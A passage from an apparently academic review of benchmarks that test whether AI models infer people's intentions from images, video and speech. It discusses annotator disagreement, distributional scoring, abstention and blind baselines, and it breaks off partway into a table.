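Researchers have argued about similar problems in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) object to the usual practice of throwing out disputed examples or settling them by majority vote. They cite evidence that people disagree in consistent, reproducible ways, whereas the usual practice assumes that disagreement is random error. In one early dataset, human judges reached only 91% agreement even after researchers filtered out problematic examples.

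Jayaweera and Dorr distinguish disagreement caused by ambiguous material from disagreement caused by unclear instructions or individual annotators' habits. I think this distinction also helps with IntentBench.

The turnstile problem comes mostly from unclear instructions, and a better question would fix it. The plastic bag scene is itself ambiguous, so rewording the question would not show whether the man was worried about dust.

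People can also choose the same option for different reasons, which Jayaweera and Dorr call within-label variation. For the person braced between two walls, GPT-4o chose the answer marked correct, "To check the lighting bulb", but explained that the person was inspecting, replacing or fixing it. Students who chose that option could have had any of these purposes in mind, and the 80% rule would count them all as agreeing.

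A defender of IntentBench could reply that a test needs some agreed answers, because otherwise no model could be marked wrong. Some answers are plainly wrong, such as the option that the person on the car roof is there to kick the fridge. Exam boards drop questions that well-prepared students dispute, and few people think this makes exams worthless.

This reply justifies using IntentBench to test whether models avoid gross misreadings and whether they choose the interpretation most people favour when one option is a clear favourite, but it doesn't justify claiming that models handle ambiguous situations about as well as people do. To test that claim, researchers would need to keep the scenes on which people disagree, and perhaps compare the distribution of the model's answers with that of people's answers. They would also need to test whether a model notices when it can't tell what someone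 intends. The students could skip unclear questions, while the models' prompt told them to answer directly.

The same problem affects how we interpret the models' mistakes. In an early version of the paper, Gao and colleagues suggest that models relying on learned associations are especially likely to err when an action has several salient interpretations. That may be true, but where people also see several, some of the answers marked wrong will be reasonable minority views.

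### When a model outscores people

As the previous section reported, GPT-4o and o1 scored a few points higher than people on CoreCognition's intentionality questions. How much this result means depends on where the answer key comes from.

Suppose an answer key records the most popular reading of each of 100 scenes, and 80% of people choose that reading each time. The average person will score 80%. A model that always gives the most popular reading will score 100%, even if the people who chose other readings had good reasons. The model predicts the consensus better than a typical individual does, but it need not know any more about the people in the pictures. A group of people voting on each scene would also score close to 100%, so a fairer test would compare the model with the group's vote as well as with the average person.

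Annotators wrote CoreCognition's answer key rather than deriving it from a simple vote. But Li and colleagues rechecked the questions that people consistently got wrong, so human agreement had some influence on the key. GPT-4o and o1 could therefore lead partly because they give more conventional answers than individual people do.

Researchers would need an answer key that doesn't depend on observers' opinions to show that a model understands intentions better than people. The key could come from a goal fixed in advance or a careful report from the person who acted. A model could then get credit for correctly answering questions that most people get wrong. IntentBench's 80% rule almost always prevents this, because questions that most people answer differently from the key don't normally stay in the test.

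## How can a test score several reasonable readings?

A test can keep a disputed scene if it compares a model's answer distribution with people's, instead of marking the model against a single correct answer. An answer distribution is the share of people, or of a model's replies, that choose each reading. Suppose 100 people see a picture of a man in a fish tank with a net. 55 think he is moving the fish out before cleaning the tank, 30 that he is catching one to eat, 10 that he is removing a dead one, and 5 that he is looking for something he dropped.

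One common measure of the gap between two distributions is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people who choose option *i*, and qᵢ is the model's share. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. It equals the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

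| | Moving the fish | Catching one to eat | Removing a dead one | Looking for something | Result by answer key | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% | | |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Correct | 0.45 |
| Model B | 50% | 35% | 10% | 5% | Correct | 0.05 |
| Model C | 40% | 45% | 10% | 5% | Wrong | 0.15 |

For Model A, the sum is ½ × (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.45. Model C gets no credit under an answer key because its most frequent answer is the second most popular among people, but its answers are much closer to people's than Model A's are.

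If a model always gives the most popular answer, its distance from people's answers equals the share of people who chose something else. On a scene that passed IntentBench's 80% rule, that distance is at most about 0.20, so distributional scoring would add little there. It matters more when people are divided. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a 2023 competition on detecting sexist tweets. The team that ranked first by majority label came between 14th and 16th when the organisers compared answers with the distribution of labels.

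Total variation distance also doesn't account for how similar the options are, so a model that moves 15 points from "moving the fish" to "removing a dead one" loses as much as one that moves them to "swimming".

### Is disagreement between people more than noise?

Matching a 55/30/10/5 split in people's answers is pointless if the split comes from careless clicking. Researchers use the term human label variation for differences in answers that may reflect real differences in interpretation, and there is decent evidence that much disagreement does reflect such differences.

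The way people's answers split on an item is fairly stable from one group of participants to another. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 258 psychology experiments and randomly divided the participants in many of them into halves. In experiments with images, the answer distributions of the two halves differed by only about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 (using distance measures other than total variation).

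People who disagree are also often sure of their answers. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a statement was true, false or left open, first given a caption and later given the photograph it described. Five people judged each of 225 such pairs. Disagreement fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85 when people judged from the photograph instead of the caption. When people split three to two over a photograph, their average confidence was still 4.76 out of 6, compared with 5.41 when they were unanimous. The task was to judge whether statements fit pictures, not to interpret intentions, but the results show that people can confidently reach different conclusions from the same photograph.

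Answer keys can also differ from what most people think. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine text benchmarks, including tests of theory of mind and moral judgement. On average, people's answers matched the keys 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they matched only 45% of the time, below the chance level of 50%. To measure how human-like a model is, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing it with the distribution of human answers.

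Still, some disagreement is an artefact. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) studied emotion labels for 1,677 passages from a Hemingway novel. One of the three annotators named an emotion in only 184 passages. If researchers treat blanks as judgements that no emotion is present, the gap looks like a large disagreement about the book. Öhman and colleagues point out that vote shares don't distinguish between competing readings, different uses of the same label, and missing answers.

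Vote shares also don't show whether people disagreed about the scene or about what a badly worded question meant. At the ticket barrier, people might split 60/40 between "avoid paying the fare" and "ride on a man's neck" because they understood the question differently. A model that reproduced that split would still get an excellent score.

### How many people, and which ones?

Measuring the distribution of answers takes far more respondents than identifying the majority answer. Suppose the population splits 55/30/10/5 and a model reproduces that split exactly. If researchers ask only five people, the model's measured distance from the human answers will be about 0.28 on average, because five people rarely match the population's split. With 22 people, the number in IntentBench's human baseline, it will be about 0.12, and with 100 people about 0.06. Averaging over many scenes doesn't remove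 this error, because distances can't be negative and so the errors don't cancel out. Riedler and colleagues acknowledge that more than five judgements per item would give a more stable estimate.

The cost is manageable for a small test. Ying and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour. At that rate, and with IntentBench's limit of 90 seconds per question, paying 100 people to answer one question about each of 100 scenes would cost up to $3,750. Paying 100 people to answer all 1,503 questions in CoreCognition would cost up to about $56,000.

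Deciding whose answers to collect is harder. Bazaid and Zubiaga built a dataset of Arabic comments in three dialects, which native speakers labelled as sexist or not. In their first pilot they required only that annotators live in the right country, and some people's labels differed markedly from the rest. They then also required annotators to have been born there and to hold its nationality. This makes sense for learning how one community judges its own comments, but the choice of annotators partly determines how much disagreement the researchers find.

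A distributional score should specify the population that it compares the model with. People elsewhere may interpret improvised ladder work or a man with a bag over his head differently from IntentBench's college students. Pooling everyone can hide such differences. If 90% of people in one country and 20% in another favour the first of two readings, an equal mix gives 55%, which describes neither country.

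### Getting a distribution out of a model

When many people interpret a scene, their readings form a distribution. To get a distribution from a single model, researchers have to choose a method, and that choice can affect the result more than which model they test.

One method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Models usually choose words with some randomness, so their answers can vary, but less than people's do. In Wu and colleagues' tests, repeated answers from GPT-5.2 had 72% of the variability of people's answers, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 10% for Claude Opus. Pictures may add to the problem. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models can answer questions about ambiguous images confidently, so that repeated sampling underestimates their uncertainty.

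Giving the same answer every time may not be a fault. A person who thought the man was probably moving the fish would also say so ten times out of ten. Asking one model repeatedly is more like asking one person repeatedly than like polling many people.

Researchers can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" just before it answers. This needs only one run, but many companies give outsiders limited access to these probabilities. A model that reasons at length before answering may also have settled on one option before the probabilities are measured.

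The remaining method is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this method with two others on survey questions and book preferences. GPT-4's average total variation distance from people was 0.550 by token probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 simulated answers, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did clearly worse than that by token probabilities and clearly better by the other two methods.

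The gap persists in models newer than GPT-4. On Wu and colleagues' image experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's median distance from people's responses was 0.29 with ten repeated runs and 0.14 with stated percentages. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found large differences between the two methods when Llama 3.3 70B, an open text model, chose travel destinations.

Models A and B in the fish-tank example could therefore be the same model. It might answer "moving the fish" every time and also estimate, when asked, that only half of people would agree. Asking for percentages tests a separate ability, which is predicting people's opinions about a scene, and a model could do this well even if its own answers are firm and differ from theirs.

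### Do models know when people will disagree?

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested whether models' answers about the emotions in a text vary more when people's do. They took 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with emotions, and collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They measured the variation for each comment as entropy, which is 0 when all the answers are the same and rises as they spread out. The correlation between the models' entropy and people's was only 0.20 to 0.24. A much smaller model trained on the same kind of labels reached 0.47, so the variation in people's answers was more predictable than the four models' results suggested.

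The first half of the paper's title overstates how well the models did. Their labels matched people's fairly well for emotions that writers tend to name outright, such as gratitude and love, but poorly for approval and realization, which readers have to infer from context. Inferring an intention from a picture seems more like inferring approval or realization. The study also relied on repeated sampling, which tends to make models look too certain, and it included none of the largest models.

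The closest evidence from pictures is similar. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 open VLMs with up to 27 billion parameters, using token probabilities. The median correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photographs. On photographs, the total variation distance between the models' answer distributions and people's was 0.39 to 0.56. Part of this distance came from ordinary mistakes, since even the best model matched the majority answer on only 62% of photographs.

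Training may matter as well as size. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers against similar models without this training. On the texts that divided people most, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code, where there is one right answer, makes models worse at predicting disagreement. The study used no images and only models from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current VLMs.

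### Weighting the evidence from several annotators

*Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, November 2026) has models watch or listen to short clips of conversation and list the social signals present, such as hesitation, confusion or skepticism. These signals are closer to attitudes than to intentions, but several can be present at once, as with intentions.

At least three trained annotators mark each clip and rate their confidence as low, medium or high, which count as 0.33, 0.66 and 1. If *n* annotators mark a signal with average confidence *a*, the weight of the evidence is

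1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

so one annotator with low confidence gives a weight of 0.33, and two with medium confidence give 0.88. Models also get partial credit for near misses, at 0.66 for a closely related signal and 0.33 for a more distantly related one. This addresses the blind spot of total variation distance.

In an example from Ravi and colleagues, a clip shows uncertainty (weight 0.9) and hesitation (weight 0.6). One model lists only hesitation, and another lists hesitation and confusion, which is closely related to uncertainty. The usual F1 score combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found. The first model gets 0.67 and the second 0.50, so a model scores higher by leaving out a signal than by naming a closely related one. The weighted version ranks the second model higher, with 0.80 against 0.57 for the first.

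The weights don't form an answer distribution, because annotators who saw no signal don't lower the weight of one that others marked. A signal that one annotator in three marks with high confidence gets the full weight of 1, the same as if all three had marked it. Ravi and colleagues acknowledge this. They also set the partial credits by hand and have not checked them against people's judgments of which signals are similar. All the clips are in English, with one clearly visible speaker.

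The scores are hard to interpret too. The best general-purpose model got 40.9 out of 100 on video, and five trained people averaged 38.9 on a sample of the clips. The original annotators could use the surrounding conversation, while the models and these five people saw only the clip. Ravi and colleagues caution that a high score shows agreement with human judgement, not necessarily access to what a speaker intends.

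### Accepting several answers, or none

A simpler reform is to keep the multiple-choice format but accept more than one option. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest asking raters to mark every option they find reasonable. This distinguishes raters who find only one reading reasonable from those who find two reasonable but would otherwise have to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The model that agreed best with raters' forced choices performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for multiple reasonable answers.

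Accepting several readings makes guessing easier. If two of four options are acceptable, a random guess is right 50% of the time. The test's designers also have to decide how many raters must find an option reasonable before it counts. In the ticket barrier example, nearly everyone might accept both taking the ride and leaving the fare unpaid as answers, so the question would no longer test whether a model recognizes the purpose.

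Open answers avoid the guessing problem. A grader could score them with a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. For the man with the bag over his head, the rubric might require the answer to name a hazard that the bag could plausibly keep off, and accept sparks, dust or both. GPT-4o's explanation that a ladder was there so someone could reach the wall would get the credit that the letter it chose did not. But writing a rubric takes the same kind of judgement as writing an answer key, and large tests usually need a model to do the grading. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate the same responses ten times each, and at least one rating in five differed from the model's own most frequent rating. Those models gave overall ratings without a reference answer, so a specific rubric might make them more consistent.

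Sometimes the best answer is that the picture doesn't show which reading is right. A test could reward this answer by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and, say, 0.6 for abstaining. A model gains by answering only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. On the fish-tank scene, where the most popular reading has 55% support, a model that estimated this support accurately would abstain. But a model that abstained on every question would score 60%, so the test also needs clear scenes on which abstaining earns nothing.

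Riedler and colleagues' task includes something similar, since "left open" is one of its three answers. On photographs where most people chose that answer, the models' accuracy ranged from 42% to 84%, so some fairly small models can often recognise that a picture leaves a question open. Social Signal Bench also accepts an empty list, but that means no signal is clearly present, not that it is unclear which signal is present.

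Even a test that rewards models for abstaining on ambiguous scenes needs several people to judge every scene. Asking people whether they are sure isn't enough to identify which scenes are ambiguous. If five people split three to two on a scene, most of them may still be confident that the picture settles the question, and only comparing their answers reveals the disagreement.

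## Can speech, video or wider context settle what a person intends?

Test designers can add information to an unclear scene until one reading stands out, instead of scoring several readings. They might show the picture that goes with a puzzling remark, provide a recording of the speaker's voice, or include what happened before and after an action.

A new fact helps to the extent that it fits one intention better than the others. This is the idea behind inverse planning, which means inferring a goal by asking which goal would make the observed action a sensible choice. The usual version applies Bayes' rule:

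P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 55% chance that the man in the fish tank with a net is moving the fish before cleaning the tank, a 30% chance that he is catching one to eat, and a 15% chance that he has some other purpose. A video then shows him lowering a live fish into a bucket of water. If the probability of this action is 0.8 for someone moving fish, 0.2 for someone catching dinner, and zero for the other purposes, the products are 0.44, 0.06 and zero. Dividing each by their total of 0.5 gives an 88% chance that he is moving the fish and a 12% chance that he is catching dinner. The video makes his intention much clearer but doesn't settle it, because he could be keeping the fish alive to eat later.

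### A puzzling remark and the picture that explains it

*VAGUE*, a benchmark by Nam, Ahn and colleagues that appeared at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, tests whether models can use a picture to understand an indirect request. It has 1,677 pictures, of which 1,144 are movie scenes and 533 are frames from first-person video. In each item, someone outside the picture indirectly asks a person in it to do something. The intention is therefore the speaker's, whereas IntentBench's questions are about the people in the picture.

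In one item, people are sitting around a dining table and the speaker asks one of them, "did someone forget to pay the electricity bill?" The correct answer is that the speaker wants the lamp adjusted to give better light.

For VAGUE, GPT-4o looked at each picture and wrote a plain request. Human raters scored each request from 1 to 5 and kept those that got at least 4. GPT-4o then rewrote each request as sarcasm, as a joke and as an idiom, without naming the action or the main object. Raters chose the best version and kept it if it scored at least 3. VAGUE's answer key is different in kind from IntentBench's because the intention came before the remark. GPT-4o wrote the remark to express that intention, though no real person had it.

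Each wrong option represents a particular mistake. In the dining table example, "check for billing errors" is a literal reading of the remark, "open the curtains" depends on something that isn't in the room, and "check the candle" would fit a different scene. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a complaint about darkness could be a request either to turn on a light or to open the curtains. The picture shows no curtains, so here it is a request to turn on a light.

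The table gives accuracy on the movie scenes for models that received only the text, the text with a short caption that the model wrote itself, or the text with the picture. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Model | Text only | Text and caption | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 69.5% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.2% | 62.4% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.6% | 55.6% | 74.2% |
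| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% | 25.6% | 46.8% |

Pictures clearly help. Without them, the smallest model in the table scored far below chance, so it must have systematically chosen wrong options, most likely the literal ones. GPT-4o's text-only score, its blind baseline, is well above chance. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the options, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did almost as well without that advantage. Both models did better with a caption than with the picture itself, which Nam and colleagues traced to fewer mistakes about what was in the scene.

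People scored 94% on a sample of 400 items, compared with 72.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The model chose the literal reading 60 times and people chose it four times. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may well be smaller now.

### The same request in two scenes

A model can get a VAGUE item right because it used the picture or because the correct option sounds likely even without it. Matched pairs help separate these explanations. The two items in a pair differ only in one relevant feature, and that difference reverses the correct answer.

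Xin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?*, built such pairs for models that take sound as well as video. In one pair, someone asks how to use the clear space in the middle of a table. She needs a place to work in the version where she is painting, and a place to display her finished paintings in the version where visitors are looking at them. In other pairs, the model should reply in one version and stay silent in the other, for instance because the speaker is talking to a friend rather than the assistant.

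The O-IN-Bench benchmark has 1,000 samples in Chinese and English. An automated system writes a script for each scene, generates a video from it, and checks the scoring criteria against the video. As in VAGUE, a written plan fixes the intention in advance.

Models answer in their own words or with a marker that means silence. When a scene calls for a reply, another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, makes three yes-or-no judgements. L is 1 if the reply is in the right language, I is 1 if it addresses the right person and request, and C is 1 if the help fits the facts and constraints of the scene. The score is

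L × I × (1 + C) / 2

so a model that understands the request but gives unsuitable help gets half credit.

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 59.6 out of 100, the highest of 30 model configurations. It passed 74.4% of the judgements about the request but only 42.6% of those about the content of the help. Without a human score, we can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to strict criteria. But the gap between the pass rates suggests that recognising what someone wants is easier than giving the right help.

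The results on matched pairs are less impressive. The top five configurations fully passed both versions in 19.5% of 147 pairs, compared with the 19.0% expected if success on one version were unrelated to success on the other. A model that understood what mattered in a scene should pass both versions more often than that.

Part of the reason seems to be that the models tend to answer. When one version was a conversation between friends, the top five models made the same choice, to reply or stay silent, for both versions in 71.1% of pairs. They did much better when a speaker withdrew a request, making the same choice in only 8.4% of pairs. The percentages imply that only 18 pairs included a conversation between friends, so the figures for those pairs are rough. Even so, Gemini 4 Argon made the same choice in five of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16, although their overall scores were almost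 identical.

Tone and expression can also signal what a speaker wants from a listener. In *UUBench*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe someone who calls a friend's move abroad "a great opportunity for her" in a low voice, looking down. She may want the listener to acknowledge that she's sad about it. They tested nine talking avatars on 216 clips of people speaking. On a scale from −3 to +3, the avatars' replies averaged between 1.01 and 2.03 for general quality, but every avatar averaged below zero for responding to needs conveyed by the face, gaze, head or hands. Voice and video gave the annotators more evidence, but they still had to infer each speaker's intention, so the answer key is less secure than the one in O-IN-Bench.

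### Combining text, picture and sound

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed each of the 327 questions in *TRIAD* so that answering it requires a text, a picture and a sound clip. Any two of these are meant to leave at least two answer options open, and all three together exactly one. Five annotators checked this for each question. The questions cover many kinds of ambiguity besides intention, such as whom a pronoun refers to.

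The table shows accuracy on single questions for people, who answered a sample of 100, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models.

| What they received | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text, picture and sound | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| Text and sound | 72.5% | 87.1% |
| Text and picture | 68.3% | 82.9% |
| Text only | 41.8% | 85.7% |
| All three, but no answer options | 88.4% | 18.4% |

Gemini lost less than five points when it received only the text. If the text left two or more equally likely options, no method could average above 50%. The wording of the questions and options must therefore make some answers more likely than others, and Gemini is better than people at exploiting this. People scored only 46.7% without the text, but about 70% when either the picture or the sound was missing, which is also too high for the items to be working entirely as designed. The annotators checked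 whether other options were still possible, not whether they were equally likely. In the fish-tank example, dinner is still possible after the man uses the bucket, but the guess that he's moving the fish will usually be right.

TRIAD's questions also come in groups of two to eight that share a scene but differ in a detail, such as tone of voice, that changes the correct answer. Gemini answered every question correctly in 71.2% of groups, compared with 91.6% for people. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't hold a stable interpretation of a scene. But the average group has 3.8 questions, and a model that gets each one right 90.4% of the time, independently of the others, would get every question right in about 0.904^3.8, or 68%, of such groups. Gemini's group score is therefore roughly what independent mistakes would produce. As in O-IN-Bench, a correct answer to one version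 is little evidence that the model will get the next one right.

The drop to 18.4% without answer options is large, but the score counts refusals and malformed replies as wrong. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's scores on items with one, two and three ambiguous sources imply an overall accuracy of about 89%, but the paper gives 78%. The broad pattern is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

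### How a video test can establish the right answer

Video can show what happened before and after an action, but test designers still need a way to establish what the person intended. Their methods differ in how much they rely on observers.

MMToM-QA, a 2024 benchmark, has 134 household videos in which a simulator sets the person's goal, so the answer key doesn't depend on observers' opinions. But its world is simple. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Video-Only ToM* that MMToM-QA's scenes involve only one agent and that simulated scenes lack the visual richness of real ones.

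A goal set in advance may also be impossible to infer from the video. If a simulated person walks towards a fridge that contains both milk and juice, the program specifies which one she wants, but even a perfect observer would be wrong half the time. A question about her goal is fair only after she has done something that distinguishes the two possibilities.

A single fact can change what someone's actions suggest about their preferences. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) gave GPT-4o a written description of someone who walks far enough to see whether a Japanese restaurant is open, then turns round and eats at a Chinese one. The route suggests that the Japanese restaurant was the person's first choice if it is closed, but shows no clear preference if it is open.

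When asked directly, GPT-4o gave a ranking with Japanese food first and Chinese second almost the same small probability whether the restaurant was closed (1.2%) or open (1.9%). Gelpí and colleagues then had GPT-4o estimate how likely each step would be under each of 20 possible preferences, and combined the estimates using Bayes' rule. This method gave the same ranking a probability of 48.4% when the restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open. GPT-4o could supply useful estimates but needed help to combine them. When the restaurant was open, the method also spread much of its probability over several explanations, as it should when the behaviour doesn't settle what the person prefers.

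EgoToM uses real first-person video and has questions about the camera wearer's goal, beliefs and next action. If a recording continues after the clip ends, it can show what the wearer did next, but it can't directly show what they believed and may not reveal a goal they gave up.

Liu, Li and colleagues report that some models did about as well as people on questions about goals. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.0% and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86.9%, while people who saw the last 30 seconds of the video scored 88%. The models did much worse on the other questions. Gemini scored 46.7% on beliefs and 40.1% on next actions, compared with 72% and 78% for people. These are 2025 models, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap, but the difference between question types fits the view of Beaudoin and colleagues that theory of mind is not a single ability.

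Longer clips didn't help people on this test. Those who saw only the last five seconds scored 89% on goals, 71% on beliefs and 77% on actions, each within a percentage point of the group that saw 30 seconds. The final moments apparently contained nearly all the useful evidence.

*IntentQA* relies on human annotation. Its expanded version (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has 16,297 questions about 4,303 videos of daily life. The researchers selected actions that serve different purposes in different settings. For example, someone pointing at a cup may want water during a meal, or may want the cup washed if it is in a sink full of dirty ones.

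The questions and answers came from an older video dataset. At least three annotators checked each sample, and Li, Wei and colleagues kept it only if all three agreed. But the checks they describe are about the action, such as whether it is visible and whether a person performs it, so agreement doesn't confirm that the answer marked correct gives the right intention.

People scored 78.5% on the test's five-option questions. GPT-4 scored 54.6% without seeing the video, far above the 20% expected from guessing. The best system Li, Wei and colleagues built also gave GPT-4 a description of the video and a smaller video model's rating of each option. It scored 64.8%, so the visual information added about ten points.

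They also made the test harder by replacing one wrong option with a slightly altered version of the correct answer. When they swapped in a similar verb, people's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 76.2% and the GPT-4 system's fell from 64.8% to 59.7%. Some of the new options may be just as good as the original answer. One question asks why a girl put her hands on the floor before standing up. The answer marked correct is "support herself", but the GPT-4 system chose the altered option, "balance herself". She could easily have been doing both, so this is another choice between true answers, and video can't settle it.

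*IntentVLM* reports that a system built on the open model Qwen3-VL scored 85.2%, higher than people scored on the same test questions. The system was trained on IntentQA's training set of more than 12,000 questions, so it could have learned which kinds of answers the dataset favours as well as how to interpret the videos. On separate validation questions it scored 79.9%, so its lead over people may be small.

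Free answers are harder for these systems than choosing from a list. IntentVLM's best free-answer score was about 21 out of 100, but this measures word overlap with the reference answers, so a reasonable answer can score low: "make a hot drink" shares no words with "prepare some tea". In EgoToM, which provides a better comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right goal from a list 86.0% of the time, but only 20.2% of its free answers about goals were both true and informative. Most of the rest were too vague. Of all its free answers about goals, 75.5% were true but only 35.3% were informative.

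### Seeing what the person sees

A request such as "bring me that one" is unclear in writing but may be obvious to someone who can see where the speaker is looking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HEIR*, measured how much seeing the speaker's gaze helps. They recorded 17 people making 1,836 requests in their own words to a household robot that a human operator controlled remotely. The participants wore glasses that filmed their view and tracked their gaze.

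Zhang and colleagues then gave Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, different amounts of this information and asked it what the person wanted. The first score in the table measures how well the model filled in details such as the objects and destination. The second measures how accurately it located the objects, and the third measures how often it produced exactly the right sequence of movements and handling steps.

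| Information given | Request details (F1) | Object location | Exact plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the request | 59.5 | 20.5% | 30.3% |
| Robot's view | 71.2 | 54.9% | 63.5% |
| Robot's and person's views | 74.9 | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| Both views, plus a centre-of-view control | 74.9 | 71.4% | 75.1% |
| Both views, plus measured gaze | 77.2 | 77.7% | 78.1% |

The robot's own cameras helped most. The person's view added another 16 points on object location, which makes sense because some objects were visible only from the person's side.

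The last two rows give the best comparison for judging the value of eye tracking, because the control presumably assumes that people are looking at the middle of their view. Using their actual gaze instead added 6.3 points on location. The three-point gain on the exact plan is less convincing, since the percentages imply about 370 test requests and a difference of 11 requests between the two rows.

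The answer key may make gaze look more useful than it is. Annotators used the speech, the video and the measured gaze to decide what each person wanted, so the model did better with gaze partly because the annotators had used it too. However, the recordings continue until the robot has carried out the request, which gave annotators evidence about the outcome that no single photograph could provide. The participants were also following planned household scenarios, so the general purpose of a request was seldom in doubt.

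### What a settled answer can't test

Added context can make an answer key more secure, but a single item still may not show whether a model used the context. In the fish-tank example, a model that always says the man is moving the fish will be right about the bucket video even if it ignores the bucket. A second video, in which he puts the fish on a chopping board, would reveal the problem because the same answer would be wrong.

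But neither video would test what the model does when it can't see where the fish goes. Observers disagree about the photograph, and most would give the same answer after watching either video. Models in real use often have to respond before they get the useful evidence. A robot that sees the man with the net may need to decide whether to fetch a bucket, fetch a frying pan or ask.

O-IN-Bench preserves some of this uncertainty. In one category, the speaker's goal is unclear, so the assistant should ask a question. In another, the evidence is too weak for a firm answer, so the assistant should qualify its reply. The best scores in these categories were 61.0 and 44.6, compared with 75.0 for direct requests. Current models seem better at using context that settles a question than at detecting when context leaves it open. But the scripts determine in advance which requests are unclear, and the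 benchmark scores whether a model gives the right kind of reply, not whether it identifies the plausible readings.

A test could measure both abilities by showing the same scene twice, first without the deciding clue and then with it, and comparing the model's answer distribution with people's each time. If the model interprets the scene as people do, its answers should be spread out at first and then converge. TRIAD already compares performance with and without each source of information, but it records only one answer per question. When Gemini picks the right option without the sound clip, that single answer doesn't show whether it was certain or guessed correctly among several readings it considered possible.

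## Do models need the picture to answer?

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 85.7% of TRIAD's questions right from the text alone, so its high score with pictures and sound is weak evidence of how well it used them. Some of IntentBench's questions are also easy to answer without the picture.

In the noodle item, the options are to eat a small fan, to cool herself, to cool the hot noodles faster, or to drink soup. Someone who hasn't seen the picture can work out much of it from this list. It probably shows a fan, since one option is to eat it, and food, since two others mention noodles and soup. People don't eat fans, and drinking soup doesn't require one. Cooling herself would explain the fan but not the food. Only cooling the noodles explains both, and it is the answer marked correct.

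Another item shows a person on a ladder leaning against a railing. Gao and colleagues offer three options: to test the quality of the fence, to test the quality of the ladder, or "To climb higher to repair the room" (probably a misprint for "roof"). GPT-4o correctly chose the third, explaining that the person seemed to be trying to reach the roof. But people climb ladders far more often than they test them, so most readers would choose the same option without seeing the picture.

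Cruder cues seem to help less. A common trick in multiple-choice exams is to pick the longest option. In the 12 examples from the December 2024 version of the paper, the longest option is correct only four times, about what we'd expect by chance. D is correct in five of the ten examples with four options, but that could easily be luck in such a small sample.

### Scoring a model without the picture

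A blind baseline is a model's score when it gets the question and options but no image. Subtracting it from the model's score with the image shows how much the image helps. For example, the image raised GPT-4o's score on VAGUE's movie scenes by 18.7 points.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured blind baselines for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used six benchmarks, three general and three medical or biological, none of which tests intentions specifically. They gave each model the usual prompt without the images or video, and didn't mention that anything was missing.

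They report that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the blind score was larger than the further gain from images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal scores without images. However, this comparison counts lucky guesses as part of the blind score. One benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. Random guessing would score about 50% on it, and images could then add at most another 50 points.

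The table subtracts chance accuracy for two of the benchmarks. MMMU-Pro has college-level questions with four options, and MedXpertQA-MM has medical questions with five. The blind scores come from the numbers of correct answers that Asadi and colleagues report.

| Benchmark and model | Blind score | Score with images | Gain from images | Blind score minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
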